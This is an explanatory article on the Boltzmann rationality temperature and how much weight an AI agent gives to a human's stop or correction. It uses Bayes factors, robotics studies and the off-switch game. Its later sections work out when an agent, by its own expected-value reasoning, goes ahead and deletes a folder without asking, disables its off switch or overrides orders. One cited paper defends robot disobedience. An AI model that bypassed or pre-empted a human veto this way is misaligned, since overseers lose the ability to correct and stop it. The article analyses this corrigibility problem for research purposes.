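# Boltzmann rationality temperature and the weight an agent gives to human corrections

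## What is the temperature in a Boltzmann model of human choice?

Boltzmann rationality is a mathematical model of choice in which a person usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, and errs less often when more is at stake. Psychologists and economists use the model, and computer scientists use it to help machines infer what people want from what they do. A single number, the temperature, sets how much error to expect from the person. It also helps determine how far a machine should revise its conclusions when someone objects to what it is doing. An objection is strong evidence that something is wrong if the person seldom errs, but no evidence if she chooses at random.

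Suppose a software agent that manages a user's files is about to delete a folder of old backups. Based on what it has observed, the agent assigns a 99% probability to the user being better off without the folder and 1% to her being worse off. Before it acts, she tells it to stop. The folder may matter, or she may have misread its name and would be better off without it. To weigh these explanations, the agent needs an estimate of how often she would say stop by mistake, which the Boltzmann model provides.

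### The choice rule

A person who follows the model picks an option c with a probability that grows exponentially with its value to her:

P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c))

Here r(c) is the reward of the option, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably she picks the better option. Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the options turns them into probabilities. At β = 0 every option is equally probable, and as β goes to infinity the probability of the best option approaches 1. The temperature is the inverse, T = 1/β, so she makes many errors when the temperature is high. The name comes from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over states of different energy, and they spread more evenly at higher temperatures.

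With only two options, letting the agent go ahead or stopping it, the rule becomes a logistic curve. Let u, the stakes, stand for how much better the proposed action is than stopping, with a negative u for a harmful action. Then

P(stop | u) = 1 / (1 + exp(βu))

| βu | Probability that she stops a good action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

The curve is symmetric, so the same figures give the probability that she allows an action that is harmful to the same degree. The formula depends only on the product βu, so no one can infer β from a person's choices without first fixing the scale of reward.

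*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to derive the rule, in which a person perceives each option's value with some random noise added and takes whichever option looks best. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), her choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Multiplying the values by β has the same effect on her choices as multiplying the noise by T, so the temperature is the size of the noise, in the same units as the reward. If the noise in the user's judgement is half as large as what she stands to gain from the deletion, βu is 2 and she wrongly says stop about one time in eight.

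The Boltzmann model describes a particular kind of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality represents an inability to optimise the true reward, not learning or exploration. A user who says stop because she falsely believes the folder holds her only copy of something makes a different kind of mistake, and real errors may not follow the Boltzmann rule at all.

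### From a choice to a conclusion about what someone wants

A learning agent has to apply the choice rule in reverse, inferring a person's values from their choices. It starts with several reward hypotheses, each a possible account of what the person values, and assigns each a prior probability. When the person makes a choice, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each prior by the probability of that choice under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting posterior gives more weight than the prior did to hypotheses under which the choice was likely.

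For two hypotheses the arithmetic is easier in odds:

odds of bad to good after the stop = odds before × P(stop | bad) / P(stop | good)

The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the objection is if the action is bad than if it is good. The agent with the backup folder starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the deletion is bad. Suppose that a wrong deletion would harm the user as much as a right one would benefit her, and that βu is 2 if the deletion is good. She then says stop with a probability of 88% if the deletion is bad and 12% if it is good, so the Bayes factor is about 7.4. The odds become 7.4 to 99, and the probability that the deletion is bad rises from 1% to about 7%. After updating correctly on her objection, the agent still assigns a 93% probability to her being mistaken. At β = 0, the Bayes factor would be 1 and her objection would not change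 the agent's estimate.

### Reading a stop as a choice between options

Saying stop does not look much like picking from a menu. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out how to treat it as one. Their recipe needs a set of options from which the person chose, perhaps without thinking of it as a set, and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour whose reward the robot can evaluate. Behaviour here means a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a robot goes through. Any feedback that fits the recipe counts as a reward-rational choice, and a good deal fits:

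| What the person does | Options she chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | The trajectories themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectories themselves |
| Pushes a robot arm off its path | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Off: the motion so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory |

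In the backups example, "stop" corresponds to the outcome in which the folder stays, and silence to the one in which it is removed. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the values of those two outcomes. Because the agent updates its probabilities over what the user values, one "stop" also affects how it treats other folders later.

Nobody observes the set of options, which is the approach's weak point. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may infer a worse reward if it gets the implicit set wrong. If the user never noticed that she could have let the deletion run and restored the folder afterwards, an agent that counts this among her options will misread her. Jeon and colleagues also describe information that the simple reading ignores. A person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain in words what she wanted, and the robot can learn from that choice too.

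The formalism combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, under the assumption that they are independent given the reward. Each piece can have its own β. A designer could therefore set a higher temperature for hurried stops than for careful demonstrations, or the reverse, and the agent would draw different conclusions from the same behaviour.

### Why an exponential?

Many formulas would make a mistake less likely the more reward it loses. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions over her choices would fit. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out of these, because any other would build in an assumption without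 evidence.

The derivation is short. Maximise the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), under two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and the average reward Σ p(c) r(c) equals the best reward minus ε. Setting the derivative to zero for each option gives

ln p(c) = β r(c) + constant

where β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint on average reward. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann rule. A smaller shortfall ε goes with a larger β. When ε equals what a person would lose by picking at random, β is zero, and for someone who does worse than random it turns negative.

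When there are only two options and they differ in value, the average shortfall already determines both probabilities, so entropy plays no role. The derivation also finds the β that matches ε for one set of options at a time. It doesn't show that a person should keep the same β from one decision to the next, so holding β fixed is a separate assumption, and a strong one when the stakes are high. For example, suppose a user loses 0.1 units of reward on average in every decision between two options. If the options differ by 1 unit, she errs 10% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 2.2. If they differ by 10 units, she errs 1% of the time, and β is about 0.46. An agent that fitted 2.2 to her small decisions and kept it for the large one would expect her to err about once in 3.5 billion times.

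### Where the rule came from and who uses it now

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the rule its classic form in 1959. His axiom of choice requires that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available. The Boltzmann rule satisfies this axiom because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit model, and its version for pairs is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

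Cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe then proposed, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, that people make sense of one another by inverting a model of a roughly rational agent. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this idea in three experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and either judged what the figures were heading for or predicted their next moves. The models assumed that the figures took the best action only with some probability, and they accounted for the participants' judgements with good quantitative accuracy. These experiments are evidence about how observers interpret behaviour, but they do not measure how often people err when they act, which an agent needs to know before it can decide how much weight to give a human's instruction to stop.

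Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that recovers a reward function from behaviour, adopted the same device. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir used an expert's actions to update a prior over reward functions. They scored each action by the total reward expected from taking it and then acting optimally, and they saw it as an advantage that their method did not need to assume an infallible expert. A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a maximum-entropy version, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it.

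*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the rule as the standard model of human decision-making in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. For stop signals, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-option formula as Jeon, Milli and Dragan, comparing the halted trajectory with the robot's planned one. The analysis then lets β go to infinity, which makes every stop a hard constraint that rules out all rewards under which carrying on would have been better. After one stop, the agent with the backup folder would go from 99% confidence that carrying on was better to zero.

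Even such perfectly reliable stops gave limited evidence about the reward. Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback in a small grid world, using five pieces of one type at a time. Stops ruled out fewer candidate rewards than demonstrations, comparisons or corrections did, because a stop only compares the rest of one trajectory with standing still. Stops did better in a maze with lava, where they beat randomly chosen comparisons. Avoiding the lava mattered most there, and the stops clustered just before the robot would have entered it. The teacher in these experiments was a simulated expert who knew the true reward, so the results show how informative a stop can be but don't account for human error.

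*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boltzmann form for comparisons and demonstrations but a hazard model for stops. In the hazard model, the chance of an intervention at each moment rises with the reward the agent has forgone so far. A person in that model never stops an agent that has acted perfectly, so the model excludes the kind of mistaken stop that the backup agent treats as possible.

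### A clash of symbols

Papers use β for different things. Jeon and colleagues use it for reliability, as do Baur and colleagues, who call it the "inverse temperature". Ramachandran and Amir write α for reliability and give the temperature as 1/α. But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a much-cited analysis of when a robot should let a person switch it off, uses β for the temperature T, so it divides by β where the others multiply. In its model, the human lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), so β = 0 describes a perfectly rational person and β = ∞ a random one.

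Confusing the two conventions reverses the conclusion about how much weight a human's correction should get. In *The Off-Switch Game*, β is a temperature, so with stakes of 1, a β of 5 describes someone who errs 45% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If β is misread as a rationality coefficient, the same person appears to err only 0.7% of the time, and their instruction to stop would carry great weight.

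## How far can one objection move a confident agent?

How far a "stop" should move an agent depends on the stakes, how confident the agent was beforehand, and what that confidence was based on. The numbers for the backup agent come from worked examples, not from measurements of real users.

### The Bayes factor of a stop

Suppose an action is worth g more than stopping if it is good, and b less than stopping if it is bad. Under the two-option rule, the person stops a good action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βg)) and a bad one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βb)). Dividing the second by the first gives the Bayes factor:

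K = (1 + exp(βg)) / (1 + exp(−βb))

When the stakes are equal (g = b = u), this simplifies to exp(βu), because the numerator is exp(βu) times the denominator.

Each objection subtracts βu from the agent's log-odds that the action is good. An agent that is 99% confident starts with log-odds of ln 99, or about 4.6, so one objection brings its confidence below 50% only if βu is greater than 4.6.

| βu | Bayes factor | Probability that the deletion is good after one objection | Independent objections needed to go below 50% |
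|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 98% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 97% | 5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 93% | 3 |
| 5 | 148 | 40% | 1 |

When the stakes are equal, a single objection changes the agent's decision if the person's error rate is lower than the probability the agent initially gave to being wrong. The agent started with a 1% probability that the deletion was bad, so the threshold is a 1% error rate, which corresponds to a βu of 4.6. A user who errs 12% of the time can't overturn a 99% belief by objecting once, even if the agent updates correctly.

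A more confident agent needs more objections, but the number grows slowly. An agent that starts at 99.99% needs about twice as many as one that starts at 99%, because ln 9,999 is about twice ln 99. When βu is 1, it needs ten objections instead of five. These counts assume that the person's mistakes are independent, as if she considered the folder afresh each time she spoke. Research on physical corrections gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

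### Why a feared disaster adds so little

In the Boltzmann model, even an enormous possible harm adds little weight to an objection. As the feared harm b grows from zero, the denominator falls from 2 towards 1, and K rises towards 1 + exp(βg) without ever exceeding it. The size of the harm can therefore change the Bayes factor by a factor of two at most, whereas K grows exponentially with the hoped-for gain g.

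An objection is strong evidence that a deletion is bad only if the user rarely objects to good ones. She is already nearly certain to stop a disastrous deletion, so a worse disaster would barely raise that probability. How often she would stop a good deletion depends only on βg. Suppose the old backups take up so little space that deleting them barely helps, with βg = 0.1. The model then predicts that she would stop a good deletion 47% of the time. Her objection therefore multiplies the odds that the deletion is bad by at most 2.1, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. It would take seven independent objections to bring the agent's confidence that the deletion is good below 50%.

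Few people would interrupt nearly half of a program's harmless chores, so this ceiling comes in large part from the model. The Boltzmann rule assumes that people choose almost at random when one option is only slightly better than the other, so an agent that uses the rule will discount objections to the very actions it could most easily give up.

### A change of belief and a change of action

Low weight in the Bayes factor doesn't mean that the agent ignores the harm. An agent that maximises expected reward should carry on only while

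(odds that the action is bad) × b/g < 1

Suppose that the harm from losing the folder is 60 times the gain from deleting it, with βg still at 0.1. Before the objection, the left side is 60/99, about 0.61, and the agent deletes the folder. The objection multiplies this by 2.1, giving about 1.27, so the agent should now leave the folder alone, although it still assigns almost 98% probability to the deletion being good.

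With equal stakes and a βu of 2, the objection shifts the agent's belief more, lowering the probability that the deletion is good to 93%, but the agent still goes ahead because the expected reward favours it. So an agent's confidence after an objection is a poor guide to whether the objection stopped it. This analysis treats "stop" as evidence for the agent to weigh, and doesn't address whether the agent should be able to overrule a veto at all.

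### When the confidence came from the same person

These examples take the agent's 99% confidence as given. Suppose instead that the agent started at even odds and became confident because the user had approved similar deletions, with the same equal stakes. Each approval multiplies the odds that the deletion is good by exp(βu), and an objection divides them by the same factor, so one objection exactly cancels one approval, whatever β is.

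| βu | Probability that the deletion is good after six net approvals | After one objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 62% |
| 0.77 | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 99.9994% | 99.995% |

Net approvals are approvals minus earlier objections. Six net approvals outweigh one objection in every row, and would at any positive β, because raising β increases the weight of the objection and the earlier approvals by the same proportion. A designer who raised β to make such an agent more responsive to a single "stop" would only make it more confident.

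The two kinds of feedback may have different coefficients, as the formalism of Jeon and colleagues allows. Let β₁ apply to the approvals and β₂ to the objections. After n approvals and m objections,

log-odds that the action is good = L + u(nβ₁ − mβ₂)

where L is the log-odds from everything else the agent knows. If L is zero, a single objection outweighs n approvals when β₂/β₁ is greater than n. Only the ratio of the coefficients affects which side wins. If L is large, because the designer wrote in a strong prior or the agent has other evidence, the absolute size of the coefficients matters as well, since raising both leaves L where it was. The same person's objection can thus be decisive for one agent and negligible for another with the same β and the same 99% confidence.

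Approval is often just silence. In the two-option reading of the off switch, doing nothing is also a choice, so the agent can treat each step the person doesn't interrupt as evidence of approval. If each of these steps has a βu of only 0.1, an agent that started at even odds reaches 99% confidence after 46 steps. That confidence is reasonable if the person was checking every step, but if she had left the room, the agent has learned nothing from her silence.

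Effort also upsets the symmetry. People must take some trouble to object, and models of physical corrections usually subtract a cost for it. Let objecting cost k, in the same units as reward. With equal stakes the Bayes factor of an objection becomes

(1 + exp(β(u + k))) / (1 + exp(β(k − u)))

If the effort of objecting, k, equals the stakes, u, and βu is 2, an objection multiplies the odds that the action is bad by about 28, compared with 7.4 if objecting took no effort. Silence multiplies the odds that the action is good by only about 2, because a person might well put up with a bad action to avoid the effort of objecting. One objection then outweighs four silences, and at a βu of 5 it outweighs thirteen. With effort in the model, β no longer cancels out, and an agent that leaves effort out will treat silence as stronger evidence that its action is good than it really is.

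### Different coefficients for different kinds of feedback

Designers have often given every kind of feedback the same coefficient, which is a concern if the ratio of coefficients matters this much. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work typically either left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for all types of feedback. They argued that people may find it much harder to demonstrate a task than to say which of two attempts was better, and that the coefficients should reflect this.

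One of their simulations used a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. With these values, one comparison outweighs nine stops in two-option choices with equal stakes. With a common β of 1, the nine stops would easily outweigh the comparison. The simulated agent also used β to decide what to ask for next, and the correct values were especially important for that decision. An agent with the default β underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

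Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations in a small grid world. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting coefficients to each person's data improved what the agent learned from demonstrations and didn't worsen what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study shows that reliability can differ between kinds of feedback when one of them is hard to give. It didn't include stops, so it can't be used to estimate how reliable people's stops are relative to their comparisons and demonstrations.

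Two agents that agree on β and on the stakes can still draw very different conclusions from the same intervention if they assume the person had different options. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between off and nothing, but in Ghosal and colleagues' model the person sees the robot's whole planned path and picks when to stop it. Suppose there are ten such moments, all equally good, and one option to let the robot finish. With equal stakes and a βu of 2, the Bayes factor of a stop falls from 7.4 to about 1.7. It falls because ten of the eleven options are stops, so a person who chooses partly at random will stop a good action more often.

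Ghosal and colleagues also proved that when a person makes a mistaken choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the backup example, if the user wrongly stops a good deletion, the agent will find it harder to infer her true reward the more reliable it assumes she is. In their simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side.

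The advice to set β low needs care when the agent is already confident. Part of the argument for it is that with a perfectly rational person, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation at any β, so a low value does little harm if the agent began with a uniform prior. The backup agent began at 99 to 1, so a low β is hardly cautious, because it leaves the original belief almost unchanged and the agent deletes the folder.

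### What a push tells a robot

Work on learning from objections is most developed in robotics, because people can correct a robot arm by taking hold of it. A push contains more information than a stop, because it also indicates which path the person would prefer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the formalism of Jeon and colleagues to corrections, but it uses changes to the whole trajectory as the options instead of single pushes.

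Some methods use no temperature. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) uses only the direction of each correction. Each one rules out the objectives under which moving in that direction would be no improvement, and the paper proves that the robot's estimate converges on the true objective if every correction points in a direction that improves the motion. The method gives each correction full weight, however confident the robot was, and makes no allowance for mistaken ones.

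In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues let the robot infer the rationality parameter β along with the objective, so that it gives little weight to a push none of its hypotheses can explain. An earlier version of this work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), describes this as learning "conservatively".

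### When corrections belong together

Most of these methods add up evidence one correction at a time, as the table of repeated objections does. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can work badly. In its example, two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants the bag moved to the other side without being squeezed or stretched, but she can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm towards the right place and deforms the bag a little. Her second moves the other arm the same way and restores the bag's shape.

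Taken alone, the first push is evidence that she doesn't care about the bag. A robot that treats the pushes as independent draws that conclusion and then needs further correction to reverse it, while one that considers them together can infer that the squeeze was a step toward something else.

Li and colleagues built this into the likelihood. They gave each sequence of K corrections a score:

D = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

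Here ξₜ is the robot's trajectory after the t-th correction, R is its reward under a given hypothesis, and aₜ is the force the person applied. The first sum counts the reward of intermediate trajectories as well as the final one, and α sets how quickly older corrections lose importance. The second sum penalizes effort. The probability of the sequence is proportional to exp(D), so α acts like a separate rationality coefficient for each correction.

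To compare hypotheses, the robot then estimates the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have reached under each candidate reward, and divides exp(D) by the exponential of that maximum. If the user didn't care about the shape of the bag, her second push would have wasted effort she could have used better. The hypothesis that she doesn't care therefore explains the pair of pushes poorly, even though it explains the first one well, so the robot can learn more from the pushes together than from each one separately.

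Nine people tried the task with real robot arms, giving five sets of corrections each. The robot had to work out which of three candidate rewards the person had been told to convey:

| How the robot used the corrections | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Only the final trajectory | 53% |
| Each one independently | 31% |

On average, the independent method did no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. Repeated corrections led the robot further from what people wanted. The correct reward was sometimes the most probable one at first, but further pushes made another reward more probable. This differs from the backup agent, for which the counts suggest that a person who is ignored need only repeat herself.

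The sample was small, and results varied widely between participants. The experiment also guaranteed that the right answer was among the three candidates. Li and colleagues ran a second study with 15 people, who steered simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final trajectory alone was about as informative as the full sequence, because people could fix nearly everything by the end. With two robots, the final trajectory was much less informative than the full sequence. The order of corrections seems to matter most when a person can't correct everything at once.

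### What happened before the objection

When people object also depends on more than the robot's latest action. *Q-OIL* (2026) used real data on human interventions to compare the value of the robot's chosen action with that of the best available action. The ratio was nearly the same whether or not people took over, but takeovers followed a plateau or a drop in progress. If people step in because a robot has not made progress for some time, an agent that attributes the intervention to its latest action will draw the wrong conclusion.

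Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found something similar in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. In their study, 120 participants supervised a robot arm as it fitted shapes into holes, and corrected it 3,585 times. The researchers trained one model to predict interventions from seven features of the robot's motion, and another from a single feature, a Boltzmann measure of how efficient the path was. The seven-feature model predicted corrections better, though removing efficiency from it made its predictions of later corrections worse. The analysis covers only the first correction in each trial, so it can't show how a second one depends on the first.

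The timing of a correction also helped the robot infer the goal. When Wang and colleagues combined it with where the person grasped the arm and which way she began to move it, the robot was more accurate than with either source alone. The advantage disappeared when they included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, by which time the arm's position already revealed most of the information about the goal. Their formula raises the likelihood of the timing to the power 0.8 and the likelihood of the spatial cues to the power 0.2. For a two-option choice with equal stakes, raising a likelihood to a power has the same effect on the odds as multiplying β by that number. The designers chose these weights, which form another ratio of coefficients.

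A single correction can also contain many comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, took 876 corrections from the same study and tried two ways of comparing the corrected path with the one it replaced. The first treated each correction as one comparison between whole paths, and the second treated it as 30 comparisons between matching points along them. The second method came much closer to the true goal, with an average error of 0.07, compared with 0.70 for the first, on a measure where zero is perfect. However, the 30 comparisons from one correction are not independent. When Wang and Fitzgerald scored possible goals, they averaged the log-likelihoods of the comparisons instead of adding them, which stops a long correction from dominating everything else merely because it has more points.

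They also used what came before the intervention, assuming that the person thought the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse. This helped predict when she would step in. Shuffling the order of the earlier values made the predictions worse for five of the six models they tested, which suggests that people respond to the trend in the robot's behaviour as well as to its current behaviour.

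The backup agent faces the same problem when the user repeats herself. At a βu of 2, three independent objections would reduce its confidence from 99% to about 20%. But if she has misread the folder's name, the same mistake will lead her to object all three times. If she is certain to repeat her first objection whether it was right or wrong, each repetition has a Bayes factor of 1, and the agent should still be 93% confident after ten objections. If she looks inside the folder before repeating herself, her second objection is new evidence, and an agent that saw her look should give it more weight than the first.

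## When does the temperature lead an agent to bypass a human veto?

In the examples so far, the user had already objected, and the backup agent only had to decide how much weight to give her objection. An agent that can predict its own response to an objection can also decide whether to give her the chance to object. If it expects her to say stop mostly by mistake, it estimates that deleting the folder without asking serves her better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this decision in the off-switch game.

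### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. The human knows U but can't write down her preferences for the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

| Robot's move | What follows | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot bypasses her, for example by disabling its off switch | U |
| Wait | The robot proposes the action, and she allows it or switches the robot off | U or 0 |
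| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |

The robot aims only to do what is best for the human. It has no drive to survive, so it has a reason to disable the off switch only if it expects her to use the switch badly.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U. If the robot waits, she gets U when she allows the action and nothing when she stops it. Without her, the robot would act if U is positive on average and switch itself off if U is negative on average. The incentive to wait is the difference:

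Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

A perfectly rational human allows every action with U ≥ 0 and stops the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99.99% sure of its action should wait for such a person, because she will interfere only in the rare case when it is wrong. The proof uses the same reasoning as the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

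This result requires her choice to depend on U. If she pressed the switch with a fixed probability regardless of U, her choice would give the robot no information about U, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. If the robot already knows U exactly, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, because a fallible human can only add mistakes.

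### Weighing the robot's doubt against human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then replaced the rational human with one who follows the Boltzmann rule. With β as the rationality coefficient, she allows an action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). They also assumed that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait becomes

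Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

C stands for a correction, in which the human chooses the opposite of what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a stop. The product |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose by waiting if the human's corrections were unrelated to the action's value.

The other term, σ²E[π′], is what the robot gains because her choices are not random. π′ is the slope of her choice curve, or how much more likely she is to allow an action if it becomes slightly better. E[π′] averages that slope over the values of U that the robot considers possible. Multiplying by the variance σ² makes her judgement worth more to a robot that is less certain about U. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to stop better actions more often, the robot should never wait.

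The proof uses a standard identity for a Gaussian variable, E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)]. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting, μ E[π] + σ² E[π′]. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting this from the value of waiting leaves σ² E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the robot.

The temperature affects both terms. For a Boltzmann human, the slope is βπ(1 − π). As β falls to zero, so does the slope, and the probability of a correction approaches one half. At β = 0, the robot loses half of μ by waiting and gets no benefit from it.

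Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ is small. The toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the car's driving, let alone respond sensibly, so β is small too. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". The example is persuasive because both assumptions clearly hold. Under the same formula, a robot would also hide the switch from a competent adult if it wrongly assumed a low β or was wrongly sure of what it should do.

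When μ is negative, a robot that doesn't trust the human switches itself off instead of asking. This also takes the decision away from her, but it is safer than acting without asking if doing nothing is harmless. When μ is zero, the robot has no preference between acting and switching off, so it waits for her decision however noisy her choices are.

### Why a robot keeps only a veto that could change its mind

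The original definition of Δ leads to a simpler test that needs neither a Gaussian belief nor a Boltzmann human. Suppose the action looks good on average, so that E[U] is positive and the robot would act if left alone. Its expected value splits into a part from cases where she would allow the action and a part from cases where she would stop it:

E[U] = E[π(U) U] + E[(1 − π(U)) U]

Waiting secures only the first part. Subtracting E[U] from the value of waiting therefore gives

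Δ = −E[(1 − π(U)) U] = −P(stop) × E[U | stop]

E[U | stop] is the robot's estimate of the action's value after learning that the human objects. If it is negative, an objection would convince the robot that stopping is better, so Δ is positive and the robot leaves the veto in place. If it is still positive, the robot would regard the objection as a probable mistake, and by its own estimate it does better to bypass the veto.

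The backup agent can apply this test before it deletes anything. It is 99% confident, the stakes are equal and βu is 2, so it expects the user to say stop about 12.7% of the time. After a stop, it would still be 93% confident, and the deletion would still be worth 0.86u on average. Waiting therefore lowers the expected value by 0.127 × 0.86u, or about 0.11u, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. It would leave the decision to the user only if βu were above 4.6, where one objection would bring its confidence below 50%.

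In the off-switch game, an agent that would dismiss a person's objection also has an incentive to prevent it. The agent's willingness to be switched off therefore cannot be relied on to protect people when it wrongly dismisses their objections.

The robot has an incentive to prevent a human veto only because the veto is binding. If it could carry on after being told to stop, it would lose nothing by asking, so it would ask every time and sometimes ignore the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation of their game, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside a sufficiently rational human and an agent with calibrated uncertainty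 about its objective.

### A worked case

Suppose the robot's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It then gives the action a 2.3% chance of being harmful. The table compares a perfectly rational human with a Boltzmann human at β = 1.

| | Rational human | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a stop | 2.3% | 27.9% |
| E[U given a stop] | −0.19 | +0.83 |
| Δ as −P(stop) × E[U given a stop] | +0.004 | −0.231 |
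| Average slope E[π′] | 0.108 | 0.192 |
| Δ as σ² E[π′] − μ Pr(C) | 0.027 − 0.023 = +0.004 | 0.048 − 0.279 = −0.231 |

The two formulas for Δ agree. With a rational human, waiting is slightly better than acting. At β = 1 the robot acts without waiting, because even after an objection it would estimate the action's value at 0.83, not far below its original estimate of 1. The logistic figures need numerical integration, but a probit approximation, which replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative bell curve of standard deviation 1.702, can be worked out by hand and gives nearly the same results: a 28.6% chance of a stop, an E[U | stop] of 0.83 and a Δ of −0.239.

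The average slope, E[π′], is higher for the noisy human than for the rational one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a loose measure of rationality, and it is very loose here because a rational person's choice curve is infinitely steep at U = 0 and flat everywhere else, while the robot assigns low probability to values near zero. Her veto is worth keeping because she makes few needless stops.

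For a Gaussian belief and a Boltzmann human, the robot should wait if and only if

β > 2|μ| / σ²

To see why, suppose μ is positive and pair each possible benefit u with the equally large harm −u. Under the Gaussian belief, the benefit is exp(2μu/σ²) times as probable as the harm. An objection multiplies the odds of the harm by exp(βu), the Bayes factor for equal stakes. If β is greater than 2μ/σ², the objection makes the harm more probable than the benefit in every pair, and otherwise it does so in none. The case with negative μ is symmetric.

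With μ fixed at 1, the threshold depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is:

| σ | Probability that the action is harmful | The robot waits if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 8 |
| 1 | 16% | 2 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.5 |

The middle column also gives the highest overall error rate the robot will tolerate. At the threshold, the human's chance of choosing wrongly, averaged over the robot's belief about U, equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts alone. With a σ of 0.5, the robot would accept a veto from someone who errs less than 2.3% of the time, but at β = 1 the human errs about 28% of the time.

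An incorrect β can therefore change what the robot does. With a σ of 1, a robot that assumes a β of 1 bypasses a person whose true β is 3, although her veto is worth having. Doubling every possible gain and loss doubles both μ and σ, which halves the threshold. The robot becomes more willing to wait when more is at stake because, in the model, people with the same β make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher.

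### The case for overriding

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defends disobedience in a setting where the human gives an order at each step before the robot acts, and the robot may follow it or do something else. She knows what she values, but her choice of order follows the Boltzmann rule, so she sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot learns about her values from all her orders so far. Milli and colleagues want a self-driving car to give way to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to let a child switch it to manual by accident.

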